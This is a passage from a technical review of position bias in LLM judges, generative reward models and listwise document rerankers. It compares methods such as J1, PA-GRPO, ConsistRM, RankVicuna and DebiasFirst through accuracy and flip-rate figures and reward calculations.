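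The last row averages the difference between the highest and lowest of the three accuracies. On PPE-IFEval, RRM-7B's accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, so at least 46.2% of its verdicts must have switched between right and wrong when the order changed. On InfoBench, RM-R1-7B (Qwen)'s accuracy differed by 11.9 points between the two orders, while Rubric-ARM scored 86.1% and 87.9%.

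The meaning of the small differences depends on where the better response appeared in the original order, which Xu and colleagues don't specify. If it appeared equally often in each position, a preference for one position wouldn't show up in this comparison. On the RewardBench sets, RRM-7B favours the second position if the first fixed order follows the loader that Norman and colleagues described, which puts every chosen response first.

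RRM-7B's results partly indicate how evenly the better responses were split between the two slots in the other sets. If the model's bias toward one slot is about the same on all pairs, a difference of 46.2 points on PPE-IFEval is possible only if the better response was in the same slot in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more. The 44-point difference on IFBench implies about the same. These two sets were therefore unbalanced enough to reveal a consistent bias in any model. By the same reasoning, Rubric-ARM's accuracy when the better response comes first probably differs from its accuracy when it comes second by less than 2 points on PPE-IFEval and less than 4 on IFBench, which is good evidence that it has almost no average bias toward either slot. The other four sets could be nearly balanced, so the small differences there are less informative.

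The flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the responses changes the verdict, is unknown. On PPE-IFEval, Rubric-ARM's accuracy was 71.8% in one order and 71.0% in the other, so the verdict could have changed on anywhere from 0.8% to 57.2% of pairs. Xu and colleagues had the verdicts from both orders and could have counted the changes.

Chance also affects some of these numbers. With random flips, accuracy should fall near the midpoint of the two fixed orders, but on FollowBench, RRM-7B's accuracy was higher with random flips than in either fixed order, and RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek)'s was lower than in either. The FollowBench set probably has about 119 pairs, because 14 of its 15 accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/119. A single pair would then change accuracy by 0.84 points. Rubric-ARM's judge samples its output at temperature 1, so part of its average range of 1.27 points is probably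 noise.

### Whether shuffling explains the stability

Xu and colleagues write that shuffling the responses during training "greatly helps reduce position bias in reward modeling" and cite this test as evidence. But the test compares five finished models that differ in their base models, training data, prompts and methods. Their ablations cover the order in which training alternates between Rubric-ARM's two parts and the reward for correct formatting. They report no judge trained without shuffling, so the stability can't be credited to shuffling alone.

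Much of the stability seems to come from something other than shuffling. Rubric-RM had no reinforcement learning with shuffled responses, yet its average range was only 2.47 points, about half that of the two RM-R1 models. The rubric may help by fixing the criteria before the judge compares the responses. The rubric generator isn't given the responses, so their order can't influence the criteria. Shuffling may explain some of the further drop from 2.47 to 1.27 points, but so may the reinforcement learning itself, which also raised accuracy, because a more accurate judge has fewer close calls in which position could change the result.

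Neither of the teams behind the less stable models, RRM-7B and RM-R1, explains in its main text how it ordered the two responses in its training pairs. RRM-7B, from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), was trained with GRPO, mainly on preference pairs, with a reward of +1 for choosing the correct response and −1 otherwise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same reward in *RM-R1*. Their model first writes a rubric or solves the problem itself, then compares the responses. They label the preferred response as either a or b, so it could be in either slot, but this doesn't establish that it was in each equally often.

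The position of the better response probably varied to some extent in RRM-7B's training data. If the better response had always been in the same slot, the model could have earned the full reward by naming that slot every time. It would then have scored close to 100% in one order and close to 0% in the other on RewardBench, but its accuracies on the Chat set were 73.9% and 82.1%. These results don't show whether its strong preference for one slot on PPE-IFEval came from an imbalance in the data or persisted despite balanced training.

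RRM's prompt tells the model not to be influenced by the order of the responses, but this instruction did not remove its position bias.

RRM and Rubric-ARM also improve accuracy by sampling several judgments of a pair and taking the majority verdict. This reduces noise, but it can make position bias worse if every judgment uses the same response order. Suppose a model is right on a pair 76% of the time in one order and 30% of the time in the other. With a majority of five independent judgments, these figures become 91% and 16%. Splitting the same number of judgments between the two orders avoids this.

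### Order when the judge rewards a policy

When Xu and colleagues use the finished judge to train a policy, they stop shuffling the responses and instead have the judge evaluate them in both orders. This does not change the judge. They describe their approach as randomizing the order when collecting reward signals, but their formula for policy training includes both orders.

For each prompt, the policy generates one reference response by always choosing the most probable next token, then samples several others. The judge compares each sampled response with the reference twice, using the same rubric, once in each order. The reward is the share of the two comparisons that the sampled response wins, so it can be 0, ½ or 1. If the judge always picks the response shown first, every sampled response gets ½. With such a judge, a single comparison in a random order would give the same average reward,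 but each response would get 0 or 1 by chance.

Even when each pair is judged in both orders, GRPO's standardization can magnify the effect of a single flipped verdict, as it does with a small position bonus. Suppose five of six responses beat the reference in both orders, and the sixth wins in only one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and ½, and the sixth response gets an advantage of −2.24, the same as if it had lost both comparisons.

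Xu and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses instead of numeric rewards. The judge compared two responses from the policy in both orders, and they kept the pair only if the judge picked the same winner both times. Jia and colleagues applied a similar filter to Claude's judgments. This filtering removes preferences that depended on order, but it probably discards close pairs most often, leaving the policy fewer examples of fine distinctions to learn from.

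Training the policy with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's rewards raised its average score on instruction-following and preference benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 provided the rewards. The two reward models differ in accuracy as well as in sensitivity to response order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the handling of order.

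## Rewarding agreement across orders: ConsistRM and PA-GRPO

Writing-Zero's reward model and Rubric-ARM's judge were rewarded for each correct verdict, regardless of their verdict on the same responses in the opposite order. This gives the same average reward to a model that is right half the time in each order as to one that is always right in one order and always wrong in the other. Random shuffling and both-order training have the same limitation. J1 and PA-GRPO make the reward for one verdict depend on the verdict in the opposite order, and both lowered flip rates further than balanced data alone. ConsistRM also rewards consistency, but it compares repeated judgments of a pair without checking them against the reverse order.

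### J1: a reward only for being right in both orders

*J1* has the simplest reward of the three methods and the most useful ablation. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO and 22,000 synthetic pairs to train judges that reason before choosing between two responses, so the judges are effectively generative reward models. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each pair in a single random order, which is random shuffling, and another on both orders in the same batch. Both versions received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. A third version was also trained on both orders but received the reward only if both verdicts were correct.

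They tested the judges on PPE Correctness, about 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench.

| Training | PPE: accuracy in the two orders | PPE: both-order accuracy | PPE: flip rate | JudgeBench: both-order accuracy | JudgeBench: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% / 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order | 58.3% / 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
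| Both orders | 59.2% / 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 58.4% / 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE Correctness, training on both orders gave the same flip rate as random shuffling, which makes sense because the two have the same expected reward. Rewarding the model only when both verdicts were correct cut the flip rate by 8 points and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in either order. On JudgeBench, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the second order, but the 5.2-point drop there amounts to 18 pairs, so I would trust PPE Correctness more.

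The ablation has no version trained on a fixed order, so we can't tell whether shuffling or reinforcement learning in general caused the fall from 44.1% to 36.7%. Much bias can also remain after shuffling. Even with the stricter reward, order decided more than a quarter of the verdicts, and a 70-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders still had a flip rate of 21.9%.

The first-position bonus b and quality margin g help to explain why the stricter reward works. This calculation is again unpublished, and it assumes the model samples its verdicts in the two orders independently. The chance of two correct verdicts is sigmoid(g + b) × sigmoid(g − b). Its logarithm is minus twice the shuffled Bradley-Terry loss, so a bonus of zero gives the highest expected reward at every margin. But if single verdicts are rewarded, the expected reward can rise with the bonus when the model rates the worse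 response higher. At a margin of −1, raising the bonus from 0 to 3 lowers the chance of being right in both orders from 7.2% to 1.6%.

Those small percentages are also the weakness of the method. With eight samples per order, a model with a 7.2% chance of success on each pair of verdicts would fail on all eight more than half the time. Every sample would then earn zero, and the model would learn nothing from that pair of responses under GRPO.

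Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a single-response judge on the same data, rewarding it when it gave the better response the higher score. On PPE Correctness, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied 9.4%, while the best pairwise judge of that size was correct in both orders on 43.9%. They conclude that scoring responses separately is the stronger approach by this measure. But the gap comes mostly from requiring the pairwise judge to be correct in both orders. With ties broken at random, the single-response judge's accuracy is 58.5%, practically the same as the pairwise judges' ordinary accuracy.

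### How PA-GRPO compares verdicts

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of responses and to answer multiple-choice questions. (They are not the Zheng and colleagues who introduced MT-Bench.) Their method, PA-GRPO, puts several orders of the same item into a "permutation group". A pair of responses has two orders, and the model writes eight judgments for each order. The software then converts each verdict from a slot label to the response in that slot.

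Each judgment receives +1 if it favors the better response and −1 if it doesn't. The software then pairs the first judgment in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both judgments in a pair receive another +1 if they favor the same response and −1 if they differ. Small terms for length and format complete the reward. PA-GRPO then standardizes the rewards using the mean and standard deviation across all 16 judgments, whereas ordinary GRPO would standardize each order separately.

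Take a pair in which X is better than Y, with only two judgments per order and no length or format terms:

| Response shown first | Judgment | Picks | Correctness | Agreement | Total | Advantage, PA-GRPO | Advantage, ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | X | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| X | 2 | X | +1 | +1 | 2 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | Y | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.51 | −1 |
| Y | 2 | X | +1 | +1 | 2 | +0.90 | +1 |

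Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal from the order with X first, because both judgments in that order received the same reward. PA-GRPO provides a signal from all four judgments, but it is somewhat noisy. Two identical verdicts on the same prompt get advantages of −0.30 and +0.90 because they happened to be matched with different judgments.

The shared mean matters most when the model always picks the first response, where ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. Under PA-GRPO, judgments with X first get +1 and those with Y first get −1, so training favours X in either position. The agreement reward contributes nothing in this case because every matched pair disagrees. All 16 judgments therefore get the same one-point penalty, and subtracting the mean removes it.

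For multiple-choice questions with four options, Zheng and colleagues use five orders: the four rotations of the list and its reverse. A judgment counts as agreeing if it picks the most frequent answer among the 40 judgments. They added the reverse because rotation alone leaves an imbalance in which option of a pair comes first, but it only partly corrects this. A comes before B in three of the five orders, compared with three of the four rotations, but D comes before A in four of the five, up from three of four.

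### What the agreement terms add to training on both orders

The relevant baseline here is ordinary GRPO on the same reordered prompts. Zheng and colleagues gave it the same training budget but treated each order as an independent sample, so for pairs it amounts to both-order training. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives consistency (the share of pairs with the same choice in both orders) followed by both-order accuracy, and the averages are simple means of the four benchmarks.

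| Version | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 25.2 / 22.2 | 34.8 / 6.1 | 22.6 / 22.1 | 31.5 / 26.2 | 28.5 / 19.2 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 68.2 / 58.0 | 48.5 / 17.1 | 61.3 / 58.1 | 76.2 / 54.8 | 63.6 / 47.0 |
| GRPO on both orders | 80.6 / 65.4 | 56.1 / 28.2 | 85.1 / 76.3 | 76.9 / 61.5 | 74.7 / 57.9 |
| GRPO with agreement reward | 83.1 / 66.5 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 85.9 / 76.9 | 79.0 / 61.9 | 76.1 / 58.6 |
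| GRPO with shared mean | 84.2 / 67.8 | 55.4 / 30.5 | 86.4 / 77.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 76.2 / 59.3 |
| PA-GRPO (both) | 88.0 / 71.7 | 58.3 / 32.4 | 87.2 / 79.8 | 82.7 / 62.3 | 79.1 / 61.6 |

The main results compare the trained judges with the untrained model answering without reasoning, which overstates the effect of training. Letting the untrained model reason raised its average consistency by 35 points. Ordinary GRPO on both orders added 11 points, and the two PA-GRPO terms added another 4.4, leaving about 21% of verdicts that still depended on order.

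The added benefit varied with the model. For Qwen3-8B, PA-GRPO raised average consistency from 77.3% to 83.7% and both-order accuracy from 65.1% to 70.4%. For Qwen3-32B, the gains were only about 1 point each, and both-order accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 45.1% to 43.4%. These figures are averages over three training runs, but the spread between runs isn't given, so a difference of 1 point means little. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3-8B got 56.7% of questions right by majority over all 24 orders with PA-GRPO, compared with 43.8% with ordinary GRPO.

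Some of the ordinary accuracies should be read with caution. A judge's accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed its both-order accuracy plus half the share of inconsistent pairs. For the Llama judge on JudgeBench, that ceiling is 53.3%, but the reported accuracy is 57.1%, so the increase from 48.2% under ordinary GRPO is not a reliable measure of the benefit.

The choice of training data probably helped both methods. Zheng and colleagues kept only items on which the untrained Llama model changed its answer when the responses were reordered. Training on these items penalises a position bonus more than training on easy ones does, so both-order training may work less well on unselected data.

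The consistency learned through PA-GRPO also partly depends on the prompt format. In training, the labels stay with their slots when the responses are swapped. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the labels along with the responses, the Llama judge's consistency fell from 58.3% to 45.5% on JudgeBench and from 87.2% to 66.9% on PreferenceBench. Rewording the instructions had little effect on their measures of bias. Anyone using such a judge should therefore keep the labels fixed to the slots, as in training.

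### Agreement on the wrong response

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment bias, where irrelevant features such as position change the verdict, from judgment error, where the judge misreads the quality of a response. Rewarding agreement alone would reduce the bias but might well entrench the error, because a judge that picks the worse response in both orders has a flip rate of zero.

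J1 avoids this by paying nothing for two matching wrong verdicts. PA-GRPO does pay for them, but the correctness term takes the payment back. Leaving out length and format, a judgment earns the following:

| Judgment | Matched judgment is right | Matched judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

A correct judgment earns 4 points more than a wrong one if the matched judgment is also correct; otherwise it earns no more than a wrong one. J1's stricter reward follows the same pattern with a difference of 1 point, so in expectation the two methods push the model in the same direction, apart from the effect of GRPO's standardization.

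This equivalence depends on the weight of the agreement reward, which Zheng and colleagues set to 1. At a weight of 2, a right verdict would earn −1 if the verdict in the other order was wrong, while two matching wrong verdicts would earn +1 each. Training would then favour the worse response on any pair that the model judges correctly less than a quarter of the time in the other order. So 1 is the largest weight at which agreement never outweighs correctness. When Zheng and colleagues tried a weight of 2, however, average accuracy on the four judging benchmarks fell by less than 1 point.

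Subtracting both-order accuracy from consistency gives the share of pairs that a judge gets wrong in both orders. For the Llama judge on RewardBench, this share rose from 15.4% with ordinary GRPO to 20.4% with PA-GRPO, so agreement on the wrong response made up 5 points of the 5.8-point gain in consistency. RewardBench was the worst case for that model. On MT-Bench, both-order accuracy accounted for 6.3 of the 7.4 points gained, and on JudgeBench and PreferenceBench the share of pairs judged wrong in both orders fell. The objection is therefore sound, and the usual safeguard is to report both-order accuracy alongside the flip rate.

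### ConsistRM: labels from repeated judgments

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the riskier method, because it rewards a generative reward model for agreeing with labels the model itself produced. It samples eight judgments of each pair, counting a verdict for response 1 as −1 and one for response 2 as +1. It then adds the average of the eight to the average of the pair's labels from earlier in training. The sign of the sum is the new label, and if the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward.

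Suppose five judgments favour response 1 and three favour response 2, which gives an average of −0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, their average is +0.33. The sum of the two averages is slightly positive, so response 2 becomes the label. The three judgments that favoured response 2 receive a reward of +1, and the other five receive −1. A judgment that matches the label can also receive 0.1 if its critique is among the most similar to the other critiques of the pair.

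None of this requires showing the responses in a second order. If seven of the eight judgments pick the first response because of its position, the label will usually follow them, and training will strengthen the bias. Redrawing the order on each pass would mean that the earlier labels came from different orders and could outvote a preference for one position. Liang and colleagues don't state whether they shuffled the responses for ConsistRM or for the baseline, which they call reinforcement fine-tuning (GRPO with human labels), so we can't treat the baseline's result as a test of shuffling.

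With Qwen3-4B as the base model, both-order accuracy was as follows:

| Version | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.7% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| GRPO with human labels | 71.4% | 51.1% | 61.3% |
| ConsistRM | 74.2% | 56.1% | 65.2% |

Ordinary GRPO gained only 1.4 points on average, while ConsistRM gained 5.3. Both-order accuracy can rise because of better judgment as well as less position bias, but the two trained models had almost the same ordinary accuracy on RewardBench, at 80.0% and 80.3%. If those figures are typical of both orders, the model got about 17% of pairs right in only one order after ordinary GRPO and about 12% after ConsistRM, which looks like a real reduction in position bias.

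The cause of the improvement is less clear. Liang and colleagues credit the better training labels, but on JudgeBench both-order accuracy reached only 52.0% with the label reward alone, and 56.1% with the critique reward added. The advantage over ordinary GRPO was also smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 1.5 points on the same benchmark, or about five pairs.

ConsistRM's labels agreed with human labels 80.25% of the time at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps, and removing the wrong ones left average accuracy practically unchanged. But Qwen3 was already a fair judge before training, and the developers had used human labels to discard pairs that it judged correctly all eight times, so the method wasn't entirely free of human labels. Self-agreement did lower accuracy in a simpler baseline that took its labels from the current majority alone. With Qwen3-8B, the baseline fell from 78.8% to 74.2%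 on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, while ConsistRM reached 79.1%.

### The cost in sampled judgments

ConsistRM computes its labels from the eight judgments that GRPO already requires. The extra work is storing earlier labels and running a separate 4-billion-parameter model over the critiques to measure how similar they are.

PA-GRPO needs 16 judgments per pair and 40 per multiple-choice question, against eight for GRPO on a single random order. Using all 24 orders of a four-option question takes 192 judgments, and on TinyMMLU, a small general-knowledge test, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by majority from 75% to 77%. PA-GRPO needs no more sampling than GRPO on both orders and differs only in how it computes the rewards. A developer who already trains a generative reward model on both orders therefore has little reason not to try an agreement term or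 J1's stricter reward, as long as both copies of each pair are in the same batch.

The three methods add no computation after training, unlike judging every pair in both orders. But they don't guarantee order invariance. The most consistent of these judges, Qwen3-32B with PA-GRPO, still changed its choice on about 12% of pairs when the order was swapped.

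## Document rerankers: random shuffling tested against no shuffling

JudgeLM's ablation started from training data that were probably already close to balanced, and the other reward models discussed so far have no version trained on a fixed order for comparison. Research on search engines provides some of the missing comparisons. A listwise reranker is a language model that reads a query and a list of documents in one prompt and sorts the documents by relevance. Two teams have trained such models with and without shuffled lists. The models trained without shuffling ranked documents much worse when the documents arrived in random order. In the clearest comparisons, shuffling during training removed roughly 80 to 90% of that loss.

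### How a reranker resembles a reward model

A search system first uses a fast retriever to fetch perhaps 100 documents, and a reranker then reorders them. The reranker's prompt has the same form as an N-way reward model's, with documents in place of responses. *FIRST* (Gangi Reddy, Doo and colleagues, 2024) labels up to 20 passages with letters and has the model predict the first letter of its answer. Each passage's score is the logit of its letter, which is the raw number behind the letter's probability. The model makes this prediction after reading the whole list, so each score can depend on every passage, unlike in Yang and colleagues' reward model, where causal attention prevents this.

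Rerankers also differ from reward models in that they judge relevance instead of preference and work with longer lists. Many of their comparisons are probably easy, because a list often mixes a few relevant passages with many irrelevant ones. Most importantly, the retriever has already put the documents most likely to be relevant first, so a reranker that favors earlier documents is using real evidence whenever the retriever is good. Position gives a reward model no such evidence if the order of the responses is unrelated to their quality.

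The standard measure is NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives the most credit for relevant documents near the top. The figures below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

### RankVicuna and RankZephyr

Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2023), in *RankVicuna*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-3.5's rankings for 100,000 queries. Their training data included each list of 20 passages in the retriever's order and in a shuffled order, with the target ranking changed to match. They kept the original order because it is closest to what the model receives in use. They trained a second version on the original order only. They tested both versions on two sets of queries, DL19 and DL20, with passages from a weaker retriever (BM25) and a stronger one (SPLADE++). When they shuffled the test passages, they averaged the results over six random orders.

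| Retriever and test set | Trained with shuffling: retriever's order / shuffled | Trained without: retriever's order / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, DL19 | 66.8 / 67.0 | 66.1 / 58.9 |
| BM25, DL20 | 65.5 / 65.4 | 64.2 / 52.9 |
| SPLADE++, DL19 | 74.6 / 72.7 | 76.5 / 58.9 |
| SPLADE++, DL20 | 74.7 / 70.7 | 75.4 / 53.7 |

With SPLADE++, shuffling the input lowered the second version's scores by 18 and 22 points, but the first version's by only 2 and 4. When the strong retriever's order was left alone, the second version scored 1 to 2 points higher than the first, because the first ignores the useful information in that order.

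The improvement is much larger than in JudgeLM, where about four-fifths of the inconsistency remained. There are probably two reasons. First, the unshuffled lists here were skewed towards the front, so shuffling could remove a bias in the data. Second, NDCG changes only when the top results get better or worse on balance, while JudgeLM's measure counted every changed verdict.

*RankZephyr* (2023), by the same three researchers, also trained on shuffled lists, with GPT-4 as the second teacher, but included no version trained without shuffling. The model's score on DL20 fell from 81.6 to 79.1 when it was given SPLADE++'s list in shuffled order. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to move several relevant documents up from the bottom of the list at once. It reads the 100 documents in windows of 20, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places at a time.

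That explanation doesn't fit NDCG@10 well. The best ten documents in each window can carry over to the next, so a reranker that always ordered any two documents the same way would produce the same top ten from any starting order. The drop must come from rankings that change with the input order or with which other documents share the window. The window does limit how many documents below the top ten can rise, which may be why a measure covering all 100 results fell further, from 57.5 to 51.1.

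### Three ways of ordering the training lists

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, built on FIRST to make DebiasFirst. They used the same base model, Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, and the same 40,000 training examples, which GPT-4 had labelled for 5,000 queries. Their ablation compares three treatments of the lists:

1. No augmentation leaves the passages in their original order.
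2. Random augmentation follows RankZephyr's method of adding shuffled lists.
3. Position-aware augmentation shuffles each list, divides it into n groups and rotates the groups to produce n different orders.

Position-aware augmentation rotates the shuffled list, which moves every passage through it, whether or not the passage is relevant. With 20 passages in four groups of five, a passage that the shuffle puts in position 3 appears in positions 18, 13 and 8 in the other copies, once in each quarter of the list. With four independent shuffles instead, there would be a 32% chance that the passage never appeared in the last quarter. Qiao and colleagues don't state which n they used in training.

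Rotation again leaves the order within pairs unbalanced, because two passages in the same group keep their relative order in all n copies. Only the initial shuffle varies that order from one query to the next.

### Weighting the loss by position

DebiasFirst also changes the loss through inverse propensity weighting, a technique search researchers use to correct for users' tendency to click the top results. The more likely an event is because of position, the less weight it receives.

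Qiao and colleagues first measured how often the released FIRST model moved passages from each input position to each output position. They took 3,000 queries with 20 passages each, shuffled each list ten times, and had the model rank all 30,000 lists. The propensity ω for a pair of input and output positions is the share of all passages that moved from the first to the second. Because the input orders were random, an unbiased reranker would have a propensity of 1/400, or 0.0025, for each of the 400 pairs.

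The weighted loss for a pair of passages is

loss = log(1 + e^(s_worse − s_better)) / [(i + j) × ω_better × ω_worse]

Here s is a passage's score, and each ω is the propensity for moving from the passage's input position to its correct rank. The factor 1/(i + j) comes from FIRST, where it gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. (FIRST's printed formula has the two scores the other way round, which would reward wrong orders and is presumably a misprint.)

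Suppose passage A belongs at rank 1 and passage B at rank 20, and the reranker tends to leave passages near their input positions. The propensities in this example are invented.

| Input order | ω for A | ω for B | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B last | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1,905 |
| Unbiased reranker, either order | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 7,619 |
| B first, A last | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 30,476 |

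The same mistake counts 16 times as much when the better passage is last. Only this ratio matters, because a separate setting scales the whole ranking loss.

The weighting has much less effect on passages that belong in neighbouring ranks. If A belongs in rank 1 and B in rank 2, one of them always starts near the front and the other near the back. One propensity is high and the other low in both orders, so their product hardly changes. The weighting therefore adds little correction to close comparisons between top-ranked passages, which matter most to a reward model.

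Weights this uneven could also overcorrect, because counting one order more heavily has the same effect as showing it more often. The weights come from an earlier model and stay fixed, so they don't shrink as the new model's bias does.

### Results by position and on average

To measure position bias directly, Qiao and colleagues took the top 20 passages for queries from MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, and moved the relevant passage through every position from 1 to 20. All 20 passages fit in one window, so the sliding window could not affect the results. The performance of the model trained without augmentation declined significantly as the relevant passage moved from first to last. Random augmentation reduced the decline but did not remove it. Position-aware augmentation gave steadier performance than either, and adding the propensity weights made it steadier still.

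DebiasFirst was steadier, but it scored below RankZephyr when the relevant passage was in one of the first three positions, and below FIRST when it was in one of the first four. Some of the other two models' advantage there comes from position bias, since a model that favours the front gets credit for leaving a relevant passage where it already was.

The next table gives the average NDCG@10 on ten datasets, and separately on DL19, with passages from the retriever Contriever.

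| Training | Average, retriever's order | Average, shuffled | DL19, retriever's order | DL19, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 50.2 | 40.3 | 57.7 | 49.0 |
| Random augmentation | 51.6 | 49.8 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Position-aware augmentation | 51.9 | 51.9 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| Propensity weights | 52.5 | 51.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Position-aware augmentation and weights | 52.4 | 52.0 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

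Shuffling the input lowered the average by 9.9 points without augmentation, 1.8 with random augmentation and practically nothing with position-aware augmentation. Random augmentation removed about 82% of the loss, close to the 81% and 89% in RankVicuna's tests with SPLADE++. Adding the propensity weights to position-aware augmentation raised the average by 0.5 points in the retriever's order and 0.1 in shuffled order, but the combination scored practically no higher than the weights alone.

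Qiao and colleagues write that position-aware augmentation beat random augmentation on 9 of 12 datasets in the retriever's order and on 10 of 12 in shuffled order, but the counts are 8 and 11 according to the scores in their table. The difference was statistically significant on four datasets in the retriever's order and seven in shuffled order. Position-aware augmentation had its largest loss on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, where it scored 3 points lower than random augmentation in the retriever's order.

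The models compared to test random against position-aware augmentation may also differ in other training settings. The randomly augmented model is probably the released FIRST model, since their scores on shuffled lists match to the decimal on all 12 datasets. Gangi Reddy and colleagues multiplied the ranking loss by 10 when training FIRST, while Qiao and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.1. Differences like this could explain part of the 2-point gap on shuffled lists.

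### Why random augmentation left some bias

One possible cause is that the model was trained on too few orders of each list. The 40,000 examples amount to eight per query. This fits RankZephyr's recipe, which uses each full list and three random subsets of it, all in both original and shuffled order. If the examples were made this way, they included only one shuffled order of each full list, out of more than 10^18 possible orders.

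Uneven coverage may be a second cause of the bias that remains under the same recipe. If half the examples keep the retriever's order, the better passage still comes first more often than not across the whole dataset. For example, if the retriever puts the better passage first in 70% of pairs, mixing in an equal share of shuffled lists lowers the figure only to 60%. By the earlier calculation, that mix favours a first-position bonus of about 0.28 at a margin of 1. More training would not remove the bonus, because it helps the model fit the data. On this account, the leftover bias comes from the unshuffled half of the data rather than from a weakness of shuffling.

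A third candidate is the architecture, which Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, tested directly by blocking attention between candidates.

The ablation only partly separates the last of these causes, the architecture, from the other two. All the variants have the same architecture, yet position-aware augmentation nearly eliminated the average loss, so the architecture does not force a drop of 1.8 points. It may still make the bias harder to unlearn. The ablation does not separate the other two causes from each other, because position-aware augmentation starts from a fully shuffled list, balances the positions and may also show more orders per query.

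The propensity weights are weak evidence for uneven coverage. Qiao and colleagues appear to have applied them to the randomly augmented data, in which case the model saw no additional orders. It still reached 51.9 on shuffled lists, the same as with position-aware augmentation. A version trained only on independent random orders, with the same number of examples, would settle the question, but they did not include one.

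Reward model developers can easily avoid this imbalance because they have no retriever's order worth keeping. Fully shuffling every sample is therefore a stronger treatment than the random augmentation in these experiments.

### A steady average does not mean a stable ranking

Position-aware augmentation made average quality nearly independent of input order, but the rankings themselves could still change. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, show how much rankings can change even when average quality barely does. They had language models rank 25 films or books presented in 20 different orders and measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

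For Llama-3.2-3B on films, agreement was 0.64 without correction. A calibration method called STELLA gave items from every input position a more equal chance of reaching the top five and put a relevant film there more often than the uncorrected model did, but agreement fell to 0.12. Another method, which picks one item at a time and reshuffles the rest, also made the chances more equal, and it raised agreement to 0.83. Rankings can therefore be very unstable even when items from every position are equally likely to reach the top five, just as the flip rate can be high when the accuracy gap is zero.

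Qiao and colleagues do not report such agreement for DebiasFirst, but they do report that combining its rankings from several shuffled inputs improved the results on DL19 and DL20. Its rankings must therefore still depend somewhat on input order, because combining identical rankings would change nothing. The gain was smaller than for FIRST and peaked after fewer shuffles (four instead of six on DL19, and six instead of eight on DL20).

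### Calibration with empty passages

Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method, CapCal, runs the reranker a second time with the same query and passage numbers but with every passage replaced by a placeholder, such as "This is a placeholder". With nothing to compare, an unbiased model would give each slot the same probability. CapCal subtracts any departure from that:

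calibrated score = P(slot, real passages) − α × [P(slot, placeholders) − 1/N]

N is the number of passages still to be ranked, and α grows with the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives four passages probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and gives four placeholders 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. With α = 1, the calibrated scores are 0.25, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15, so the second passage now ranks first.

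Lv and colleagues also used the method to look for bias left over after training on shuffled lists. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, following RankZephyr's approach. Calibration raised the fine-tuned model's score on DL19 from 61.2 to 65.5, a gain of 4.3 points, compared with 5.4 before fine-tuning. On DL22, another set of queries, the gain was 6.0 points before fine-tuning and 2.5 after. For RankZephyr itself, which has 7 billion parameters, calibration lowered the DL22 score from 75.1 to 74.6. Lv and colleagues conclude that small models cannot fully unlearn position bias from shuffled data. That is plausible, but they trained no small model without shuffling for comparison, and their training data may have had the same unshuffled half.

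The estimate of the bias also depends on the placeholder. Lv and colleagues write that calibration helped the original small model with all eight placeholders they tried, but in their table six of the eight lowered its score on DL23, from 54.6 to as little as 49.3.

A developer could apply the same idea to a pairwise reward model by scoring two placeholders and subtracting the model's preference for one position. This takes two passes per pair, the same as judging the responses in both orders, but removes less of the bias. It corrects only the position preference measured with placeholders, so it would miss any effect that depends on what the responses contain. The method makes more sense for an N-way model, where scoring every order is impractical. Even there, averaging over several orders can work better, though it takes more computation. With Qwen3-8B on DL19, calibration raised the score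 from 68.1 to 71.4, while combining ten shuffled rankings raised it to 74.0.

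## Blocking attention between candidates: shuffling compared with a change of architecture

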